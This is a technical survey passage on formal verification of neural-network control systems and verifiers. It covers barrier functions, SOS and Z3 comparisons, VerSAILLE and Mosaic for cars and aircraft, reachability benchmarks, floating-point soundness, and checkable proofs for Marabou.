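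Suppose the plant ẋ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1, must keep |x| ≤ 2. The obvious choice b = 4 − x² fails because at x = 2 even u = −1 gives ẋ = 1. The smaller set given by b = 0.81 − x² works because u = −1 gives ẋ = −0.1 at x = 0.9, and u = 1 gives ẋ = 0.1 at x = −0.9. With α = 1, the filter requires u ≤ 0.06 at x = 0.5 and u ≤ −0.69 at x = 0.8. If a network outputs u = 0 in both states, the filter leaves the output unchanged at x = 0.5 but replaces it at x = 0.8.

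*Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Zhang, Kazma and colleagues, 2026) divides the verification into correctness, meaning that D lies within the safe set, and feasibility, meaning that a suitable input u always exists. Feasibility is harder to write as a query because a counterexample is a state where every allowed u fails, which puts a "for every u" inside the search for a state.

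Farkas' lemma removes the inner quantifier. By the lemma, a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when adding nonnegative multiples of them gives a contradiction. For b = 4 − x² at x = 2, the inequalities on u include 4u ≤ −8 and −u ≤ 1, and adding four times the second to the first gives 0 ≤ −4. The solver can therefore search for a state together with multipliers, here 1 and 4, that prove no input works. This search has more variables but uses only "there exists" quantifiers.

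When each input has only a lower and an upper limit, the best choice is always at one of those limits, because the condition is linear in u. Vertovec and colleagues use this fact, so they need no multipliers.

### Z3 and sums of squares on one barrier

Zhang and colleagues applied both families of methods to a wind turbine model with three state variables. Two obey differential equations, and a degree-4 algebraic equation relates the third to them. In simulation, the system reached a state where a standard safety filter, which ignores the algebraic equation, could find no permitted input, and the protected quantity then fell 0.106 below its limit. A filter that accounted for the equation kept the quantity at least 0.0128 above the limit.

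The researchers designed the second filter's barrier, a quadratic polynomial, by hand. To verify it, they checked correctness, then checked feasibility separately inside D and on the boundary. Inside D, an input only has to satisfy its limits and the algebraic equation. On the boundary, it must also keep b from falling. In the table, d is the degree of the SOS multipliers, and "size" is the number of variables or unknown coefficients.

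| Check | Z3 size | Z3 time (s) | SOS size, d = 2 | SOS time, d = 2 (s) | SOS size, d = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 3 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.04 | 280 |
| Feasibility inside D | 7 | 120.65 | 405 | 5.77 | 8,235 |
| Feasibility on the boundary | 7 | 126.08 | 405 | 5.30 | 7,695 |
| Total time | | 246.74 | | 11.11 | no result |

SOS with d = 2 was 22 times faster than Z3. With d = 4, the problem was about 20 times larger, and Zhang and colleagues give no time because it required too much computation, even though the system has only three variables. They didn't need d = 4, since d = 2 had already produced a proof and a higher degree is worth trying only when a lower one fails.

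Z3 was faster on the correctness check, but going from three variables to seven raised its time from a hundredth of a second to two minutes. The encoding may be part of the reason. Kazma and colleagues point out that if the algebraic equation fully determines how the third variable moves, it places no extra restriction on the input. Zhang and colleagues say that this is generally true of the turbine. The check inside D then only has to establish that some input lies within the limits, which is obvious without a solver. A simpler encoding might therefore have narrowed the gap considerably.

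### Two barriers for a robot arm

The second case study was a two-link robot arm whose tip must stay below 1.8 m. This time Z3 was faster, taking 5.35 seconds to SOS's 9.47, but the two programs checked different barriers.

The SOS program checked the barrier b = 1.8 − (height of the tip), and each feasibility check had 2,565 unknown coefficients. This barrier doesn't depend on speed. If the tip is just below the limit and rising fast, no finite torque can stop it in time, so the set of all states with the tip below 1.8 m can't be invariant. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that restricts the starting states further, for example to those with ḃ + αb ≥ 0. With α = 1 per second, a tip 0.2 m below the limit may then rise at no more than 0.2 m/s. Without some such restriction, the SOS result can't mean that the arm is safe.

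Z3 checked a neural barrier with two layers of eight tanh neurons. Some of the network's inputs are based on the arm's energy, so they can reflect the arm's speed. The network stores 153 parameters, but training determined only four independent numbers, whereas training an ordinary network can change each weight separately.

Z3's exact procedure for real arithmetic covers polynomials but not tanh, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they encoded it. The three queries had only three, four and five variables, too few to give each of the 16 neurons its own. Z3 determined that none had a solution, and the paper combines these results with an analytic proof that covers the whole domain. That proof presumably deals with tanh and leaves Z3 a much smaller problem. The 5.35 seconds includes the whole checking process but not designing a network that allows such a proof, so it is weak evidence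 of how Z3 would handle a typical tanh network.

### Neural barriers with thousands of weights

Vertovec and colleagues used bound propagation to verify much larger tanh barriers. They chose tanh because it consistently gave the largest invariant sets. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers for neural barriers handled only ReLU networks, whose gradients are easier to compute.

The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex it does the following:

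1. It computes linear bounds on b and on each component of ∇b.
2. It replaces the plant's equations with a linear approximation and a guaranteed bound on the error.
3. It bounds the products in ḃ = ∇b·(f + gu) by linear functions and adds αb.
4. It checks the resulting inequality at the corners, which is enough because a linear function has its minimum over a simplex at a corner.

The small control example shows the last two steps. For b = 0.81 − x² and x between 0 and 0.9, the best input is u = −1, and ḃ + b = 0.81 + 2x − 3x². On this interval x² ≤ 0.9x, so the expression is at least 0.81 − 0.7x. This linear bound is 0.81 at x = 0 and 0.18 at x = 0.9, which proves the condition without splitting. Bounding each term separately would give 0.81 + 0 − 2.43, which is negative and so would not prove the condition.

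If the bounds are too loose, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. It can also refute an invalid barrier by using the opposite bounds to prove that a simplex contains a violation. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once.

Each row of the table gives the results for one of six systems, which have two to four states. Bound propagation verified every barrier completely. The two systems marked "n/a" have no comparison with dReal, the solver that allows a small tolerance.

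| Hidden layers of the barrier | Regions examined | Bound propagation (s) | dReal (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635.36 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820.33 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.37 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.68 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.84 | n/a |

In the cases where dReal finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster, running on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. Both programs checked the same networks, so this comparison is fairer than the one on the robot arm.

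Network size mainly affected the time per region, which was about 1 millisecond for most of the small networks and 16 milliseconds for the largest, which had roughly 66,000 parameters. The number of regions depended on the system being verified, so barriers with two layers of 64 neurons took anywhere from under 2 seconds to almost 36 minutes. The slowest case was probably a cart balancing a pole, the only system with four states. Extra states can quickly become more of a problem than extra neurons because they multiply the number of regions.

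The annual verification competition also includes certificates for control systems. Its *cersyve* benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues list in the 2025 main track, consists of ReLU networks that are small by the competition's standards, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

Fitting a control problem into the competition's format can change which system the proof covers. A related benchmark for Lyapunov functions replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This removes the sines and cosines, but a proof then applies to the approximate quadrotor. Extending the proof to the original equations requires a bound on the approximation error, as in the disc example.

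### Finding the barrier

All these running times are for checking an existing barrier. Finding one can be much harder. As with Lyapunov functions, the search is convex only if no unknowns multiply each other, and in a barrier search they can do so even when the controller and α are fixed. The proof needs ḃ + αb to be nonnegative only where b ≥ 0, so an SOS program may have to multiply b by an unknown sum of squares. The search then has to alternate between solving for b and solving for this multiplier, and may stop without finding a barrier even if one exists.

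The number of states and the degree also matter more in a search. A polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients in two variables and 924 in six. A tanh network with two layers of 64 neurons grows only from 4,417 parameters to 4,673, because only its first layer depends on the number of states. The network also needs no choice of degree, and the plant doesn't have to be polynomial.

Training does not guarantee that the network will be a valid barrier. Vertovec and colleagues describe their training as somewhat heuristic. They first teach the network to separate safe states from unsafe ones, then gradually add a penalty for sampled states where ḃ + αb is negative. Even when the penalty is zero at every sample, violations may remain between samples, and only the verifier can rule them out.

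## Joining an algebraic proof of the plant to a solver check of the network

Engineers who already know how to control a machine safely don't need to train a barrier from scratch. For cars and aircraft, researchers have proved that certain families of control actions are safe. A neural network has the same guarantee if it always chooses an action from such a family. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues built a two-part method on this idea. VerSAILLE turns a proof about the plant into a condition on the network's output, and Mosaic checks whether the network meets it. VerSAILLE aims to show in advance that the network never breaks the condition, whereas a safety filter enforces a similar one while the machine runs.

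### A family of safe actions

In the cruise control example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap grows (negative when the car is closing in) and a the acceleration of the gap:

ṗ = v, v̇ = a, with −100 ≤ a ≤ 100

Full braking is a = 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the numbers are not realistic. The controller chooses a new value of a at least every T = 0.1 seconds and must keep p > 0.

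A car that brakes fully while closing in loses v²/200 of the gap before the gap stops shrinking. Braking can therefore still prevent a crash as long as

F = 200p − v² > 0

F changes at the rate 2v(100 − a), so it stays constant under full braking. Under any other action it falls only while the car is closing in. To keep F positive throughout a control period, it is enough to check two moments:

- At the end of the period, F must be positive, which means 200(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².
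- If the gap stops shrinking partway through, it must still be positive at that moment, which means v² < 2ap.

The safe actions are full braking, which is always allowed, and every other a that meets these conditions. (The paper prints v̇ = −a in one place and also allows F = 0, but the argument works only with the sign and strict inequality given here.) At p = 5 and v = −25, F is 375, so the car can still avoid a crash. Coasting (a = 0) is forbidden because 200 × 2.5 = 500 is less than 625. The car has to brake with a above about 21.6.

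Differential dynamic logic can express the safety claim for a trip of any length. It describes the controller and plant as a hybrid program, built from assignments, tests, differential equations, choices, sequences and repetition. If α is such a program, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of α. The claim about the car is

F > 0 → [(choose a safe a; drive for at most T seconds)*] p > 0

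where the star stands for any number of repetitions. The proof is by induction. F is positive at the start, every repetition keeps it positive, and F > 0 implies p > 0. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for this logic, checks each step and passes the remaining statements about polynomials to a solver for real arithmetic.

### From the proof to a query

ModelPlex derives a formula from the hybrid program. If the formula holds for a given state and action, the action belongs to the safe family. In VerSAILLE, a verifier then searches for values of p and v where F > 0, the invariant, holds but the network's output a = N(p, v) fails the formula. If the verifier is sound and finds no such values, the car is safe for all time with the network in control. Teuber and colleagues prove this for a broad class of networks, including networks with tanh and sigmoid activations, but their software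 handles only ReLU.

The query contains polynomials but no differential equation or time limit. Expanding the first condition gives terms in v², va and a², and the second condition multiplies the network's output by one of its inputs. Ordinary network verifiers handle only linear conditions. They also accept only a single list of input conditions followed by a list of bad output sets, whereas these queries nest "and" and "or" freely. The queries for aircraft had up to 112 distinct inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep.

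### How Mosaic answers it

Mosaic converts the query into many linear ones and uses exact non-linear reasoning only where a linear query has turned up a possible violation.

1. It encloses each curve between straight lines. For v between −25 and −20, for example, v² lies between −45v − 506.25 and −45v − 500. The original polynomials stay in the formula for later.
2. It divides the input space into tiles on which the same linear input conditions hold, and collects all the bad outputs for a tile into one query. A standard DPLL(T) search would examine the same inputs again for each bad output set.
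3. An existing verifier, nnenum, checks each linear query. If it finds a violation, it also returns the surrounding region on which the network is linear.
4. The violation may be an artefact of the straight lines in step 1. Z3 therefore tests the original polynomials on that region, using the linear function in place of the network.

Suppose the network computes a = −v on such a region. The first condition then becomes 200p + 19v > 0.81v². This has only two variables, no matter how many neurons the network has, so exact algebra can handle it. Step 4 settles every candidate, so Mosaic is complete for piecewise linear networks.

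Grouping the bad outputs by tile greatly reduces the work. For one aircraft network, the logical structure allowed 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries.

### Cars, aircraft and airships

Teuber and colleagues ran their implementation, N³V (also called NCubeV), on a laptop processor. A cruise controller with four layers of 64 ReLUs was unsafe on about 3% of its inputs. In one simulation, a wrong decision near p = 5 and v = −25, where the car has to brake, led to a crash. They retrained the network twice, starting some training runs in the unsafe regions. N³V then proved it safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. The proof took between 70 and 124 seconds, depending on how finely Mosaic enclosed the curves, and 277 seconds without any enclosures.

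General-purpose solvers failed on the same query when it included the whole network. Mathematica ran out of memory. Z3 returned "unknown" after half an hour, and dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT had not finished after 12 hours.

The aircraft study used vertical collision avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each. They issue advisories such as "do not climb", and a separate network handles each previous advisory. The safe family came from an existing proof by Jeannin and colleagues. For an intruder in level flight, N³V proved two of the eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each. It found the other six unsafe. Each had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions, and listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network switches the advisory from climb to descend, which brings the aircraft dangerously close six seconds later.

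One of the two safety proofs needed step 4, because the straight-line enclosures alone left false alarms. Both proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder was climbing or descending, the networks in these proofs had counterexamples too.

The third controller steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It never crashed in 30,000 simulated time steps, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and confirmed 72 unsafe regions. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare in random wind that neither training nor testing had exposed them.

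### Enclosing trajectories for a fixed time

Reachability tools work without an invariant or a family of safe actions. They start with a set of possible states, bound the network's outputs over that set, enclose every state the plant can reach in one control period, and repeat. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the system is safe through the last control period analyzed.

The enclosures can grow even when the real system settles. Take x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x, starting from −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The true range halves at every step, so after ten steps it is about 0.001 times its starting width. A tool that bounds u separately uses only the fact that u starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and ignores its dependence on x. Its computed range therefore grows by half at every step, and after ten steps is almost 58 times as wide as the starting set. Real tools avoid most of this growth by recording how u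 depends on x, but smaller errors still accumulate.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on twelve benchmarks. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to verify some of the benchmarks. "Unknown" means the tool reached no verdict, and a dash means it reported no result.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
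| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 1 s | unknown | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
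| Cart and pole | 10 s | 227.2 (smaller start set) | unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | – | unknown |

These tools handle plants with sines, cosines and up to twelve state variables, and they can quickly find some violations. Three of them refuted the claim about an airplane controller in under seven seconds. But the controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and the starting sets are often tiny. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the range of each of six variables was shrunk by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. Spacecraft docking remains unsolved because its speed limit is a non-linear function of distance, the only such specification among the benchmarks.

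The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster. Modeling details can also change the verdict. The tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and under that assumption it refuted a claim about a single pendulum that the other three tools had proved.

Teuber and colleagues tested older versions of reachability tools on their own cruise control problem, giving them only 0.009% of the states that N³V covers. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for one 0.1-second control period, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR reached no verdict. The comparison leaves out the human work on the plant proof, which reachability tools do not need. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) has since added a mode to NNV that gives probabilistic guarantees where a sound analysis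 is intractable.

### Later work on the combination

In the 2024 example, the car in front drives at constant speed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) lets that car accelerate and brake freely, and lets the following car's braking power vary. The proofs for this model run in about three minutes, 60% of which is spent on real arithmetic.

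NCubeV found that neither of two networks trained in a highway simulator was safe. It took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions where the first network's action was outside the safe family. Such an action does not necessarily lead to a crash, but simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. The second network had been trained with frequent emergency braking and did not crash in 1,000 test runs, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions.

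Even when a network fails the condition, a runtime monitor can use it to replace forbidden actions with braking. When the car in front braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) similarly combines a proof in differential dynamic logic with runtime monitoring for a vehicle that follows waypoints.

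In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X and the network verifier each produce a proof, but the argument that joins them exists only on paper. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues move this step into software in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). Their language, Vehicle, translates one statement of the condition the network must satisfy for both the verifier Marabou and four general-purpose theorem provers. The provers still use Marabou's result without checking it.

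Their main example is a network that chooses doses of an antibiotic. The drug's concentration follows exponential curves, which Marabou cannot handle, so the theorem prover Rocq deals with them. If every earlier dose has passed its peak before the next one, the highest future concentration is at most the current level c plus the peak of the new dose. With the constants in the example, a dose D adds at most about 0.0415D, and the limit is 30. The network therefore only has to satisfy

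c + 0.0415D ≤ 30

which is linear. Marabou proved this for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines extends the result to any number of doses. Choosing a plant argument that leaves a linear condition can thus make Mosaic unnecessary, though cars with braking distances do not offer that choice so readily.

### What a person has to supply

Someone must write down the plant's equations, find a family of safe actions and prove it safe. The family must also be broad, because a network whose actions are safe but fall outside it will fail the check. But the plant proof has to be done only once, and after retraining only the network check has to run again.

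The proof usually takes an expert. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, mention a proof about a reactor's coolant system that took three days by hand. They connected the language model GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, which checks every step the model proposes. With a budget of 24 dollars for model calls, this system proved all five of their case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. For four of the five, it also worked out a family of safe actions from an informal description of the goal. None of the case studies had a neural controller, but they cover the part of the work that VerSAILLE leaves to people, although a person still has to write the plant model.

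Some plants still can't be verified this way. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes the aerodynamics of a drone modelled on a gliding seed as too complex for KeYmaera X. It instead uses two weaker checks, one of the network without the plant's dynamics and one of the whole system over a limited time.

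## Rounding errors and proofs that can be checked

Marabou computes with rounded numbers, and when Vehicle passes Marabou's result to a theorem prover, the prover accepts it without checking it. Most other programs in both families also use rounded numbers. The exceptions include Gröbner basis programs, which use exact fractions, and dReal, whose "no solution" answers are exact. In the other programs, a rounding error can make the program report a false claim as proved, for example when a path tracker loses the nearest boundary point. A second program can catch such errors if the first one records enough evidence for its result.

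### Repairing a sum-of-squares certificate

A semidefinite solver stops when its equations hold to within a small tolerance. The Gram matrix it returns therefore represents a slightly different polynomial from the one in the claim.

In the running example, the proof that w ≤ 0.1 needs a multiplier λ for which F = λw² − w + 0.1 is a sum of squares. Suppose λ = 3 and the solver returns a matrix Q with rows (0.1, −0.4999) and (−0.4999, 3.0001). With z = (1, w), this gives

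zᵀQz = 3.0001w² − 0.9998w + 0.1

but F is 3w² − w + 0.1. The squares obtained by factoring Q add up to the wrong polynomial.

One repair is to replace the entries with nearby fractions that satisfy the equations exactly, here 1/10, −1/2 and 3. The new matrix has determinant 3/10 − 1/4 = 1/20, so it has no negative eigenvalues, and factoring it gives an exact identity:

3w² − w + 1/10 = 3(w − 1/6)² + 1/60

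In this small example, the coefficients of F determine every entry. In a larger matrix, several entries usually contribute to the same coefficient, and the program spreads the correction over them.

The other repair keeps the decimals and compares the smallest eigenvalue with the error. Adding the matrix E with rows (0, −0.0001) and (−0.0001, −0.0001) to Q gives the exact matrix. This can lower the smallest eigenvalue by at most 0.0002, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of E. The smallest eigenvalue of Q is about 0.016, so the exact matrix has no negative eigenvalues and F is a sum of squares. Computing an eigenvalue also involves rounding, so the program needs a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Q, for example from interval arithmetic.

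Both repairs need some margin, and the smallest multiplier that works, λ = 2.5, leaves none. With λ = 2.4999, F is −0.000004 at w = 0.2, so it is not a sum of squares and no matrix can repair the proof. Rounding λ to 5/2 works here, but the correct value is rarely such a simple fraction. It is safer to choose a larger multiplier or claim a slightly weaker bound.

No margin exists if F is zero at some point, because then zᵀQz = 0 there for every valid Q, so every valid Q has a zero eigenvalue. Lyapunov functions always have this problem at the equilibrium. For V = x² and z = (1, x), the exact matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and an error of −10⁻⁹ in the first entry makes V negative at 0. Dropping the 1 from z leaves a matrix with the single entry 1, which has plenty of margin. Dropping it also rules out linear terms like those with coefficients of about 10⁻⁷ in the function that Detailleur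 and colleagues printed. This works because we know in advance where the zero is. A zero at an unknown or irrational point is much harder to handle.

### The ideal network and the one that runs

Every floating-point weight is an exact fraction, so a verifier can treat a trained network as a function that never rounds. A computer running the network computes a different function, because it rounds after most operations and the result depends on their order. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of additions in a network can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

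*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output of the ideal network, even if the verifier rounds. A practically sound verifier bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic guarantees only theoretical soundness.

Researchers tested eight verifiers, based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), bound propagation or both, on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Every verifier certified some images as robust for networks that could misclassify them once deployed.

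Szász and colleagues also prove that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds for a deployed network with a fixed order of operations if the verifier uses the same order and precision. If the verifier doesn't know them, the guarantee no longer holds, and they suspect that finding the worst possible order is NP-hard. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers should either verify the program that actually runs or prove that guarantees about the ideal network carry over to it.

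Ordinary networks are much less vulnerable. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) tested three image classifiers with a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For each classifier, Murray found inputs that the certifier certified as robust even though the deployed network labelled a nearby input differently. But the perturbations were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes normally used for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

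When Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, however, the same search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 370 (7.9%) of those for CIFAR-10 photographs. Neither network lost as much as two percentage points of accuracy. The danger is therefore greatest when the network being verified comes from an untrusted party.

### Wrong answers in the 2025 competition

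Rounding also affected the scoring of VNN-COMP 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When an output is very close to the limit, a difference in rounding can move it across. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years, so they scored the results under two rules. The first accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property on the scoring machine. The second also accepts one that falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

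The table shows how many answers in the main track were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The second rule added 433 errors. Each tool lost exactly as many credited proofs as it gained errors, so all 433 were "proved" answers that an accepted counterexample contradicted.

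These proofs may be correct, because the second rule can count a correct proof as an error when the claim has no margin. In the running example, w ≤ 0 is true, but w is exactly 0 everywhere, so the rule would accept any x as a counterexample. SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound because they rely on sampling. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds.

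### Allowing for the network's rounding

A Lipschitz certifier checks that the correct label's margin exceeds Lε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. To account for rounding, Murray keeps L and adds a separate bound on the rounding error at every input within ε of the original. Increasing L wouldn't be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

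Suppose the margin is 0.5, L is 2 and ε is 0.2. The ordinary check passes with 0.1 to spare. If rounding can change the margin by at most 0.01 at each of the two inputs, the certificate is still valid. If it can change the margin by 0.06 at each, the certifier must reject the input.

In tests, the new certifier rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input and processed one test set of 500,000 records. Accounting for rounding lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where using measurements from a high-precision run recovered most of those lost. Murray compared it with ERAN, the only other public verifier known to account for floating-point execution in networks this large. At 32-bit precision, ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the models because of how it accounts for its own rounding. The theorem prover Rocq has checked the theory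 behind the new certifier, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory also excludes sigmoid and tanh, which add rounding errors of their own.

A MILP can allow for rounding in a similar way, with an extra variable for the error in each neuron's sum. For a sum of n products, barring overflow and underflow, the error is at most

nu/(1 − nu) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

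where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. This standard bound holds for every order of addition. With 1,000 products, the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of absolute values. If the encoding uses the largest value of that sum over the input region, the constraint stays linear.

Rounding in the MILP solver is a separate problem. Solvers typically accept solutions that violate constraints by about a millionth. This can produce a spurious counterexample, which is easy to detect. Discarding a branch because a bound was computed slightly too low is worse, since that branch may contain a real counterexample. Szász and colleagues report that three verifiers that use numerical optimisation gave wrong results on networks designed in 2021 to exploit such errors. The verifiers based purely on bound propagation detected the problem.

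### Proof trees for Marabou

A separate program can guard against the solver's rounding errors by rechecking the solver's reasons for discarding each branch. If a branch's linear constraints have no solution, the verifier can save the multipliers that Farkas' lemma provides so that the separate program can check them.

In the running example, a violation satisfies p − q − x − 0.1 ≥ 0. The proof is a tree with one split:

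- If x ≥ 0, then x − p = 0. Adding this and q ≥ 0 to the violation gives −0.1 ≥ 0.
- If x ≤ 0, then −p = 0. Adding this and q + x ≥ 0 to the violation also gives −0.1 ≥ 0.

A checker only has to confirm that the two branches cover every x and that the sums are correct. The multipliers, all 1 here, don't need to be exact. If the solver returns 1.0001 as the multiplier for q ≥ 0, the left-hand side of the first sum becomes 0.0001q − 0.1, which is still negative because q is at most 1.

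*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added checkable proofs to Marabou. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts, so the checker cannot detect an error there. The original checker is a C++ program whose own code and floating-point arithmetic could also be wrong.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore presented a second checker, which uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is a programming language and a theorem prover, and they used it to prove that whenever the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction, with Farkas' lemma covering the leaves. At each split, any solution must satisfy the conditions of at least one branch.

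The table shows average times in seconds.

| Networks | Proofs checked | Marabou solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision prediction, 137 ReLUs | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLUs | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every proof tested. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou took to solve the query, which Desmartin and colleagues attribute mainly to exact arithmetic and data structures chosen for ease of proof. The test excluded 50 of the 506 proofs Marabou produced because they were not smaller than 5 MB.

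They also turned off an optimisation in which Marabou deduces new bounds from a ReLU, for example that its output is 0 because its input cannot be positive. The Imandra checker can process such deductions, but nobody has yet proved that part sound. Larger networks need these deductions, so the times are weak evidence of how the checker would perform on those networks.

Many of the facts that Marabou derives during a search are not needed for the final proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) traces which facts the proof depends on and removes the rest. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the running time.

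### Leaving more work to the checker

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses shorter proofs that omit the multipliers. A proof lists only the combinations of neuron phases at which the verifier closed a branch. For the running example, the list would be "p on" and "p off". The checker checks that the list covers every case, then uses the MILP solver Gurobi to confirm that each combination is impossible.

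They modified NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to write such proofs. Each verifier has about 20,000 lines of code, while the checker has 800. The test used 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons, and allowed 1,000 seconds to solve each problem and check its proof. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363 problems, compared with 70 for Marabou with its original checker.

In the best configurations, the median proof had 36 cases for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN, and the largest proof in the tests had more than 10,000. NeuralSAT's individual cases were harder to check, with a median of 545 undecided neurons compared with 179 for α,β-CROWN.

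This checker handles larger problems than the one in Imandra but offers a weaker guarantee, because it relies on Gurobi's floating-point arithmetic. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, so an error in Gurobi could affect both the original search and the check. Running a second solver would reduce this risk. Saving multipliers for each case would remove it, but some cases would need further splits first, because a single set of multipliers can refute only linear constraints.

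Another way to shorten a proof is to make the network smaller. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proofs in two parts. The first shows that every output of the original network is among the possible outputs of a smaller one, and the second shows that the smaller network is safe.

Suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.2 and 0.3, another's lies between 0.25 and 0.3, and they feed into a third neuron with weights 1 and −2. Their combined contribution lies between −0.4 and −0.2. The smaller network drops both neurons and adds an unknown number from that interval to the third neuron's input. If this makes the network too imprecise to verify, the program restores some of the detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe the proposal as work in progress and give no measurements of proof size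 or checking time.

### One identity or many cases

Each leaf of a Marabou proof resembles a simple SOS certificate whose multipliers are all constants. But a case-split proof may need many leaves, whereas a single SOS identity can cover all the cases.

Take n separate copies of the running example and claim that their outputs add up to at most 0.1. Without a split, the linear enclosure lets a copy contribute as much as 0.5. A proof that uses only these enclosures and splits on neurons must therefore split every copy on every branch, which gives at least 2ⁿ leaves. An SOS proof can handle each copy separately and add the results:

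0.1 − Σwᵢ = 2.5n · Σ[(wᵢ − 0.2/n)² + dᵢeᵢ + pᵢqᵢ]

For n = 20, this identity has 20 squares and 40 products, while the tree has over a million leaves. If the proof format can store wᵢ ≤ 0 as a lemma for each copy, a case-split proof needs only 40 leaves, so its size depends heavily on which lemmas the format allows.

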